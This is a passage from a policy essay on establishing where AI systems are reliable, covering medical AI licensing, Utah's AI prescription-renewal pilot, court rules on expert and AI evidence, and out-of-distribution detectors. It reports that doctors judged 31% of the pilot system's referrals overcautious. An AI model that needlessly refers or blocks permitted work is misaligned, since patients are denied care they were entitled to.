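An earlier proposal has the same outline but puts more weight on local permission. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues (2025) suggest an "AI residency" in accredited health systems, followed by a licence that specifies functions, patient populations and degree of autonomy. According to a summary by Penn LDI, each hospital would then decide which licensed functions to allow, and could switch the system off if its results fell below a threshold. This local control is a form of privileging, and it is the best part of either plan.

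Bergman also considers local testing essential, citing a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021) tested the program at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*).

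The two camps disagree about the value of exams. Bressman (2026) writes in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that passing a board-style exam is "no longer a meaningful benchmark" for a model, and that tests should instead look for faults that matter in use, such as inventing facts, agreeing too readily with the user, and giving different answers to the same question.

### What an exam score shows for a model

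A medical exam works for people because they acquire medical abilities together, so examiners can test a few and infer the rest. Someone who knows the right dose of a heart drug has almost always spent years on wards as well, and can see when a patient is struggling to breathe. They will probably also give the same answer next week if a colleague words the question differently.

A model can learn to answer exam questions without acquiring the other abilities the exam is meant to indicate. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues more generally that institutions have long treated competent-looking work as a sign of competence, and that AI makes that sign unreliable because it makes such work easy to produce. He suggests narrower credentials for particular uses of AI, with pilots' type ratings as a precedent.

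BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search tool, reports a score of 100% on USMLE-style questions. If other leading models do anywhere near as well, requiring a model to match the median human candidate would exclude few of them. The requirement also could not distinguish a model that is safe in a clinic from one that is not, because both would pass.

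Models that answer a question correctly once may not do so consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. The exact rates do not carry over to a clinic, because the questions were not a sample of medical work and the researchers built them from ones that some model had already got wrong.

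But the arithmetic does carry over. If a model makes the right decision 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five decisions in a row right only about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). A patient who takes three drugs and renews each every 90 days needs about twelve right decisions a year, and the chance of getting all twelve is about 69% (0.97¹² ≈ 0.69).

An exam question also supplies the relevant facts, while in practice someone has to draw them out of the patient. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2025) gave written medical scenarios to language models and to 1,298 members of the public. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using their usual sources. The models were from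 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but an exam score would not measure that.

An exam can still rule a system out. A model that cannot answer basic questions about blood thinners should have no role in caring for patients who take them. If a model passes, most of the evidence of its competence still has to come from the supervised period, and Utah's pilot shows how much such a period can establish.

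### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic, a company with a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah waived its own rules for the trial. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

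The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs that Doctronic's system may renew, including asthma inhalers, antidepressants and blood thinners. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. It verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the label and checks a national prescription database. Then it asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests, and sends the case to a doctor if anything falls outside its guidelines.

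Doctors' review of its decisions shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

Medical Economics (2026) reported a stricter rule, under which doctors review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug. The difference matters because 250 patients in total are very few for such a long list of drugs. If each patient renewed one drug and the requests were evenly spread, doctors would review an average of 1.3 cases per drug. Real requests cluster on common drugs, so doctors might review no cases for some of the others before phase two.

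Even 250 flawless renewals would not rule out a worrying error rate. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 250 cases is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, or roughly one patient in 83. The agreement also lists measures of success, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctors wanted more information, such as lab results. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors thought 31% of these referrals were overcautious. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides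 for the medical licensing board, adds that clinicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other.

These results are encouraging but limited. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they used the information the system had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the system had failed to ask about a new symptom, a reviewer might have had no way to tell. The state has since started an independent review.

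On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, with 11 of its 14 members signing. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its main clinical objection was that a renewal is a fresh medical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

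The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That answers the worry about patients in phase one, but the board also objected to the pilot's direction. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

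Delay can also harm patients, since most Utah counties are short of primary care doctors and people who run out of medicine can become seriously ill. Whether the pilot helps them is still unclear. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit.

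*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one and the state had set up a joint working group with the board. Officials have also removed one drug from the list. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the experiment included three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI. The Utah Department of Commerce limits Legion to maintenance psychiatric drugs that are not controlled substances, a narrower permission than Doctronic's.

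In response to the overcautious referrals, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Doctors' reviews of the cautious version would be weaker evidence about the tuned one. The 737 MAX raised the same problem. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

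Utah could fix much of this by treating each class of drug as a separate privilege. Doctors would keep reviewing every blood-thinner renewal until the system had handled enough of them, even if it had done well with allergy tablets. A substantial change to the system would restart the count. Rarely prescribed drugs might never qualify, which seems right if nobody has seen the system handle them.

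### Estimating performance under new conditions

A supervised period covers only the patients who happen to come in. Developers can test a system across a planned range of operating conditions, much as an examiner makes a pilot handle a failed engine. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, propose certifying a "competence envelope", the range of conditions in which both a system's predictions and its explanations stay reliable. They vary four stresses: drifting inputs, scarce data, tampering and limited computing resources.

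They also prove that an ordinary test can miss a dangerous difference between two models. Suppose two models that read X-rays are identical except that one reacts strongly to a mark that only portable machines leave on a film. If no test film has the mark, the two give the same answer on every film, so they match on accuracy, stated confidence and every other measure of their answers. When the emergency ward starts sending portable films, the model that reacts to the mark fails. The proof shows that such pairs can exist, but not how common they are.

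Adding portable films to the test would expose this fault, but a developer can't add conditions nobody has thought of. Shakhovska and colleagues therefore want certifiers to examine how a model reaches its answers as well as the answers. A hospital that can use a model only through the vendor's interface can't do that, so the vendor or an outside auditor with access would have to.

If the hospital knows how its patients differ from those in the test, it can estimate the system's error rate before using the system. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) gives a method that needs labelled cases from the test population and unlabelled cases from the hospital's. It gives each test case more weight if similar cases are more common among the hospital's patients.

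Suppose the X-ray reader has these results:

| Type of film | Share of test set | Error rate | Share in emergency ward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine | 90% | 5% | 30% | 0.30 ÷ 0.90 = 1/3 |
| Portable machine | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.70 ÷ 0.10 = 7 |

The error rate on the test set is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. With the weights, the estimate for the emergency ward is 0.9 × 1/3 × 5% + 0.1 × 7 × 20% = 15.5%. The hospital can make this estimate before the system reads any films for the ward.

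The method also corrects for missing labels. A hospital often learns whether a patient had pneumonia only if a doctor ordered further tests, and doctors order them for some patients more than others. If only half the patients of a certain kind had those tests, each one who did counts twice. The full formula is

expected error in the new population = average over the old population of [*p*_new(*x*) ÷ *p*_old(*x*)] × [*D* ÷ *π*(*x*)] × *L*,

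where *x* is what the hospital knows about a case, *p*_new and *p*_old are how common such cases are in each population, *D* is 1 if the true answer is known and 0 if not, *π* is the chance that it is known, and *L* is the size of the model's error. In experiments on intensive-care records, this estimate came closer to the true error than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

It depends on assumptions that a hospital cannot fully check. Cases that look the same must be equally likely to be pneumonia in both populations. This may be false if a shadow on the lung is more often tuberculosis in one of them. Among cases that look alike, whether a doctor ordered further tests must also be unrelated to the true diagnosis.

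The two populations have to overlap as well. If the test set contains no films of children, *p*_old is zero for them, and calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. The method can show how a system will do when familiar cases arrive in new proportions, but before the hospital uses the system on children, someone has to label some of their films and test the system on those films.

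## How courts decide whether an expert may give a particular opinion

Courts judge expert opinions one at a time, whereas hospitals and licensing boards judge practitioners before the work starts, usually for a whole class of tasks. Before a jury hears an expert, the judge decides whether the opinion is *admissible*, meaning that the jury may hear it. Expertise alone does not make an opinion admissible, so a judge might let a toxicologist describe what a solvent does to the liver, but not tell the jury that it caused the claimant's lung cancer. Deployers face much the same decision each time an AI system receives a new kind of input, because the system's good general record may not cover that kind of input.

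### The American test

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert opinions. The witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party calling the witness must also show that, more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or settle a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
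- (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Conditions (b) to (d) date from 2000 and came from three Supreme Court decisions. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the families of two children born with limb defects blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Published studies of human patients had found no link, so the families' experts relied on animal experiments, chemical comparisons and a reanalysis of the human data. Many courts at the time asked only whether a method was generally accepted in its field, a test from the 1923 case *Frye v. United States*. The Supreme Court told federal judges to assess reliability more broadly. They could consider whether anyone had tested the method, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often it gave wrong answers,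 and how widely scientists accepted it.

The Court also required the expertise to "fit" the dispute. In its example, an astronomer's knowledge of the phases of the moon helps a jury decide whether a particular night was dark, but not whether someone was likely to behave irrationally because the moon was full.

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned whether experts' data supported their conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician and a smoker, developed lung cancer after working around chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited a study in which infant mice developed tumours after huge injections of PCBs. Joiner was an adult with a different type of cancer and a much smaller exposure. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data, and need not accept the expert's word that the data support it. An engineer would call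 this a problem of distribution shift.

### One opinion from start to finish

The third case, *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on practical experience, such as engineers. In July 1993 a rear tyre blew out on Patrick Carmichael's minivan, and the crash killed a passenger. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, planned to testify that a tyre defect had caused the blowout. His opinion predates the present wording of Rule 702, but it shows how each part of the rule works.

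Carlson had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had worked for Michelin for ten years, so he was qualified. His testimony also easily met condition (a), since few jurors know why tyres fail.

The data under condition (b) were weaker. The tyre was about five years old and bald in places, and it had at least two badly repaired punctures. Carlson had formed his initial opinion from photographs and could not say whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000.

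His method, which falls under condition (c), was to look for four signs that someone had driven on the tyre while it was underinflated or overloaded, such as extra wear on its shoulders. If he found fewer than two, he concluded that the tyre was defective. The Court saw no evidence that other experts in the industry used this two-sign rule, or that any article supported it.

Carlson's opinion was weakest on condition (d), the application of the method. He found traces of all four signs but considered each too slight to count. His conclusion therefore depended on telling normal wear from abuse by sight and touch, when he could not estimate the tyre's mileage.

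The Court accepted that an expert can often learn a good deal by inspecting a tyre, but the question was whether Carlson could reliably work out why this particular tyre had failed. The trial judge decided that he could not, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling. A developer could make the same mistake by arguing that image classifiers are reliable in general when a hospital needs to know whether one is reliable on portable X-rays of children.

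### What changed in 2023

Many judges did not apply the conditions this strictly. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, notes that courts had often treated the conditions as questions of weight, meaning how much the jury should believe the evidence. A judge who doubted that an expert had enough data might still admit the opinion and let the jury decide whether the data were enough.

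An amendment that took effect in December 2023 wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule and made clear that the party offering the expert must meet it. It also changed condition (d), which had required the expert to have applied the method reliably and now requires the *opinion* to reflect a reliable application. This change is meant to stop experts from claiming more than their methods support. For example, a fingerprint examiner who has compared two prints carefully still should not tell the jury that there is no chance of a mistake.

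### England and Scotland

British courts ask similar questions but exclude less. In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), the UK Supreme Court heard the case of a home carer who had slipped on an icy path while visiting a client. A health and safety consultant had testified about the employer's risk assessment and about attachments that would have given the carer's shoes more grip. A Scottish appeal court had ruled most of this evidence inadmissible. The Supreme Court disagreed and set out four considerations: whether the evidence will assist the court, whether the witness has the necessary knowledge and experience, whether the witness is impartial, and whether a reliable body of knowledge supports the evidence.

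The four considerations in *Kennedy* include impartiality, which Rule 702 does not mention, but no equivalent of *Daubert*'s list of scientific factors. The UK Supreme Court did insist in *Kennedy* that experts give reasons, and said that an expert's bare assertion carries little weight.

In England, a party in a civil case needs the court's permission to call an expert, and judges should allow only the expert evidence reasonably required to resolve the case. Most civil trials have no jury, so the judge can hear a doubtful opinion and give it little weight. In 2011, the Law Commission proposed a statutory reliability test for expert evidence in criminal trials, which have juries. The government declined to legislate, and the courts instead adopted a list of factors for judges to consider, including the quality of the data behind an opinion.

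*Griffiths v TUI* (2023) shows how much English courts rely on cross-examination. Peter Griffiths fell ill on a package holiday in Turkey, and a microbiologist reported that the hotel's food or drink was the probable cause, but explained his reasoning poorly. The holiday company called no expert of its own and did not cross-examine the microbiologist, yet the trial judge rejected his conclusion. The UK Supreme Court held that this was unfair because the microbiologist had no chance to answer the criticisms. A lawyer can ask a microbiologist why he ruled out other causes, and his answer may supply the missing reasoning or show that he had no good reason. An AI system's explanation of its output is much weaker evidence of how it reached that output, so a court that usually relies on later questioning has more reason to demand test results at the start when the evidence comes from AI.

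### How well judges screen

Gatowski and colleagues (2001) interviewed 400 American state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers*. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but when the interviewers asked how they would use *Daubert*'s factors, only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates, compared with 71% for peer review. A judge who understands error rates still has to ask which cases a given rate came from.

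An experiment by Kovera and McAuliff (2000) found a similar weakness. They gave 144 Florida judges descriptions of a sexual harassment lawsuit and of a psychological study that an expert wanted to present. Some judges read about a sound study and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws did not significantly affect whether the judges would admit the study. But the judges had only a written summary, and in a real case the opposing lawyers would probably point out a missing control group.

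The formal test may matter less than one would expect. Defendants can sometimes move a lawsuit from state court to federal court, which applies *Daubert*. If *Daubert* is stricter than *Frye*, defendants in *Frye* states should be more eager to move their cases, and less eager once their state adopts *Daubert*. Cheng and Yoon (2005) tested this in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* and found no such change. This evidence is indirect because it measures the choices of defendants' lawyers rather than judges' rulings.

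*Daubert* could still have made judges more careful everywhere, whatever their state's formal test. In Federal Judicial Center surveys, 75% of federal judges in 1991 said they had admitted all the expert evidence offered in their most recent civil trial, compared with 59% in 1998. So judges seem to have become stricter without becoming good at telling sound studies from flawed ones. A court deciding on an AI system will need independent technical help, and should not have to work out the system's error rate from the parties' competing claims.

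### Why criminal courts screen less

Courts in the United States seem to be least strict about expert testimony when someone's liberty is at stake, the opposite of what one would expect. Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, found that civil defendants won most of their challenges to the reliability of plaintiffs' experts in federal trial courts, while criminal defendants nearly always lost their challenges to the government's experts.

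Groscup and colleagues (2002) examined 693 appeals in criminal cases and found that *Daubert* had not changed how often courts admitted experts. Trial judges had admitted about 96% of the prosecution's experts and 8% of the defence's. The sample exaggerates this contrast because most appeals come from convicted defendants, who challenge rulings that went against them. But this bias does not explain why the rates stayed the same after *Daubert* was decided in 1993.

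Money is part of the explanation. A drug company can pay several scientists to challenge a plaintiff's study, while a public defender may have to ask the judge for funds to hire one. Precedent also matters. Courts had accepted fingerprint and firearms evidence for decades before *Daubert*, and a judge who excluded it would cast doubt on many earlier convictions. Courts continued to admit most forensic methods even after the US National Research Council concluded in 2009 that none except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty.

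Facial recognition and DNA software often reach court through criminal cases, so they tend to arrive where screening is weakest.

### A rule for AI evidence

Rule 702 lets a judge examine an expert's reliance on an AI system, but it does not clearly apply when a witness reports a system's output without giving an expert opinion. For example, a police officer might run a face through a recognition program and report the match while knowing nothing about how the program works.

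In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended a new Rule 707 for public comment. The rule would have covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it would have had to meet conditions (a) to (d) of Rule 702. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

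The committee published the draft in August 2025, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that the phrase, read literally, covers a computer printout. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

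Commentators also disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence. A few commentators saw no problem yet and wanted the committee to wait and see how AI developed. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

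A witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) urged the committee to write standards for machines instead of borrowing Rule 702's vocabulary for human experts. The drawback is that AI evidence would then face different rules depending on whether an expert testified.

Others feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to replace experts with software. Roth answered that the existing rules already let them. Her point is strong, because the draft would have added a test where there may now be none.

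The committee produced a new version in May 2026. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", requires a party to give notice before using such evidence, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the system has not been shown to be reliable. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the system was trained and showing that it had a low error rate in validation studies.

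The expert might appear only before the judge, and once the judge had admitted the evidence, the party could present it to the jury with no expert to cross-examine. The committee recognized this problem and suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume a machine's output is reliable. Requiring the expert to appear at trial as well would protect defendants better than a warning.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead use the hearsay rules, which generally stop witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin would treat the chatbot's statement as hearsay, so courts could admit it only under an exception to the hearsay rule. The committee thinks hearsay law is a poor fit because its remedy is to bring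 the speaker to court for cross-examination. Bellin's plan would sensibly start from exclusion, but Rule 707 would lead judges more directly to the tests behind an output.

### The decision to wait

The committee chose to consult technology experts first rather than send the new version out for comment. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) listed the meeting for 15 October in Boston. The accompanying symposium was to consider whether Rule 707 was needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. It would also cover a separate draft, Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, which raise the question of whether a recording is genuine rather than whether a system's conclusion is reliable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that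 only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced a deepfake challenge.

Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules, which falls short of a decision to drop them. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of Rule 707 could take effect for more than three years, even if the committee revives it. Ontario is moving faster. Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that the province's rules committee expected to have the text of its own rules in November.

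### Similar to the case at hand

The part of the American draft most useful for AI oversight is in its explanatory note. Under the note, a judge should consider whether the training data represent "the population involved in the case at hand" and whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand".

Suppose a shop's security camera films a thief from above in poor light, and the police use a face-recognition program to search for the face among driving-licence photographs. The developer may have trained the program on people of every age and skin colour, but if all the test photographs were well lit and taken from the front, nobody has shown that it works on this image. Conversely, a program tested on suitable images can have a good average result but a poor one for people like the suspect. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and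 Technology tested programs that check whether two photographs show the same person, and many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

The question about validation matters more for AI oversight because a verified domain depends on testing. The composition of the training data is still a useful warning about where to test.

Judges can disagree about how closely the conditions in which a method was tested must match those of the case. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, a Michigan laboratory used a program called STRmix to analyse DNA on a pistol. The DNA came from three people, and the program estimated that the defendant had contributed 7% of it. In 2016, a council of scientists advising the president had found good evidence for such programs on three-person mixtures only when the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Laboratories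 replied in 2018 with results from 2,825 mixtures, some with much smaller contributions.

The trial judge excluded the evidence in 2019. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 2021, citing the program's testing, low error rate and wide acceptance. The laboratories responded appropriately by testing the program on mixtures where its reliability was in doubt. A court should then ask for the error rate for mixtures at around 7%, since good results on easier mixtures could hide poor results on these.

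The more narrowly similar cases are defined, the fewer test results there are for each kind. If five conditions affect the accuracy of a system that reads X-rays, such as the patient's age and the type of machine, and each has three values, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A test on 10,000 films would have about 41 films for each combination on average. Even if the system got all 41 right, its true error rate for that combination could be as high as 7% (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05). A hospital therefore has to decide which differences matter enough to test separately, and should record why it ignored the others.

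### What a deployer would have to record

The note also suggests that judges look at what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. To be ready for all of these questions on any film, the hospital would need something like this:

| Question | Record before use | Record at each use |
|---|---|---|
| Do the training data represent this patient? | The developer's counts of training films by age, sex, machine and other relevant conditions | The same details for this patient and film |
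| Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances? | Test results for each condition, with the number of films, the date and the system's version | The version and settings in use, and any condition outside the tested range |
| Can someone check the output later? | A preserved copy of each version, or guaranteed access to one | The film, any instructions, the original output, and what staff did with it |

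If the system reads a portable film of a six-year-old and the test report covers no children, the records show at once that the film was outside the verified domain. Most hospitals could not fill in the first row themselves because the developer holds the training data, so they would have to demand the counts when they buy the system.

Keeping the film itself matters because the hospital may not know in advance which conditions affect the result. If researchers later find that the system misreads films showing a pacemaker, the hospital can search its archive for those films even though nobody logged pacemakers. For a language model, the equivalent is the full request, including any documents the model received. The deployer also has to save the original answer, because running the request again may produce a different one.

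Federal prosecutors now have a reason to look for such records. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026) describes a Justice Department memo of 3 December about companies under investigation. Under the memo, prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and its AI systems did. The memo creates no new legal duties, but it singles out "zero data retention", which means the AI provider does not store requests and answers. Prosecutors should ask whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. Hospitals have good privacy reasons not to let a vendor hold patients' films, but they can keep the films and outputs in their own archives.

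## Software checks that an input or answer lies inside the verified domain

Software can automatically refuse a film if the hospital's records show that the patient was six years old or that the film came from a portable machine. That works only for conditions that someone thought to list, and a film can be unfamiliar in other ways, for example because a new brand of machine prints a marker in the corner. Engineers therefore write programs, called detectors, that examine the input itself and score how unfamiliar it is. This is called *out-of-distribution detection*. Engineers can use it to ask a version of proposed Rule 707's question about every film as it arrives, namely whether the validation cases were similar enough to the case at hand.

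Most detectors compare an input with the training data. A hospital that wants to enforce a verified domain could instead compare the input with the films from its validation tests.

### Scoring a single film

The simplest score is the system's own confidence. A classifier gives each possible label a number, and a formula called softmax turns the numbers into probabilities:

*p*(*c*) = exp(*z*_c) ÷ [sum of exp(*z*_j) over all labels *j*],

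where *z*_c is the number for label *c*. The confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and the detector flags a film if it falls below a chosen threshold. A variant called the energy score takes the logarithm of the sum in the brackets, so it also depends on how large the numbers are overall.

A second approach measures distance. Before it chooses a label, the classifier reduces the film to a list of numbers called features, written *e*(*x*) for film *x*. A common measure of how far these lie from the features of familiar films is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

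*d*²(*x*) = the smallest value, over all labels *c*, of (*e*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − *μ*_c).

Here *μ*_c is the average of the features for familiar films with label *c*, and Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Dividing by Σ gives more weight to a difference from the average in a feature that varies little. With a single feature, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the nearest average.

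The third score is a likelihood ratio, *p*_out(*x*) ÷ *p*_in(*x*), which compares how probable the film is among out-of-domain inputs with how probable it is among familiar ones. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that this is the best possible score, since by a classic theorem of statistics no other score catches more out-of-domain inputs at the same rate of false alarms. However, a hospital rarely knows *p*_out, because it would need to know what kinds of unfamiliar film it will receive.

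Suppose the classifier uses one feature. Familiar films have an average value of 0 and portable films an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1 and a bell-shaped spread. The likelihood ratio then works out as exp(2*x* − 2), where *x* is the feature's value. Two films arrive:

| | Child, portable machine | Adult with an enlarged heart, fixed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Feature value | 2 | −3 |
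| Numbers for the two labels | 4 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Confidence | 98% | 73% |
| Squared distance | 4 | 9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 7.4 | 0.0003 |

Confidence and distance both rank the adult's film as more unusual than the other film, although only the adult's film is inside the domain. The likelihood ratio ranks the two correctly because it uses information about portable films.

### What most detectors measure

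These numbers are invented, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that real detectors make the same mistakes for the same reason. Low confidence means that the classifier does not strongly favour any one of its labels, and a large distance means that the film's features are atypical. Neither is the same as coming from outside the domain. Training a classifier to tell cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so it may label an aeroplane "cat" with high confidence.

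In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it labelled with 95% accuracy. They then showed it photographs of dogs. AUROC, the usual measure of a detector, is the chance that it gives a random out-of-domain input a more suspicious score than a random familiar one, so random guessing would score 0.5. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537, because the classifier's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats.

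Larger models had similar trouble. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. With thresholds set to pass 95% of familiar images, detectors that used confidence or a related score also passed more than 60% of out-of-domain images on average. They made the opposite error too, because photographs containing several objects made the classifier unsure even though they came from the same collection as its training data. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from out-of-domain images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

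The test on text used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and is right 96.3% of the time. Over 95% of sentence pairs from a different collection passed the check. That may be less bad than it sounds, because the second collection poses the same task and the model might do well on it.

Detectors fail partly because a model's features lack some of the information needed to tell familiar images from out-of-domain ones. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both kinds of image, an advantage ordinary detectors don't have. Even with features from the largest model they tested, its error was over 5% on a difficult set of images. Detectors also fail because most features are irrelevant to the comparison. Keeping only the most useful features improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best selection for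 one kind of out-of-domain image made the detector worse on others.

The usual fixes have costs or gaps of their own:

- Developers can train the classifier to be unsure about a set of unrelated images. In the experiments this caught more images of new kinds of object, but it also cut accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the classifier should have been able to handle.
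- They can add a label for "anything else". A classifier of keyboards and porcupines, trained with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of anything else, then recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.
- They can train several models and treat disagreement as a warning. With more training data the models agree more, including on inputs from outside the domain.

Li and colleagues call using a classifier that has seen only familiar data "fundamentally flawed". That seems right for inputs close to the domain, which should worry a hospital most because a child's chest looks much like an adult's. But it is too strong a criticism of every use. A detector that catches a photograph of a knee is still useful, and their own tests show that training on larger and more varied data generally helps. Some bad results also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026)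 found that one widely used benchmark had included a category from the training data in its out-of-domain set. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

### What newer detectors add

Some recent methods try to separate a classifier's confidence from whether the input belongs to the domain. A classifier uses only part of its features to compute the number for the label it chooses. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) reports that the remainder tends to point in a characteristic direction for each label when the image is familiar, and in some other direction when it is not. The method measures how closely an image's remainder matches the average for its label, puts this on the same scale as the energy score, and adds the two. It can therefore flag an image that the classifier labels confidently but whose remainder does not match.

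Across five combinations of model and image collection, CORE had the highest average AUROC of the 17 methods compared, at 84.9%, against 79.2% for plain confidence. This is a real improvement, but with the threshold set to classify 95% of one group of images correctly, CORE still misclassified 59.2% of the other group on average. It also did less well when the out-of-domain images closely resembled the familiar ones. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that the corresponding error averaged roughly 75% to 82% in a comparison of a dozen or so standard detectors.

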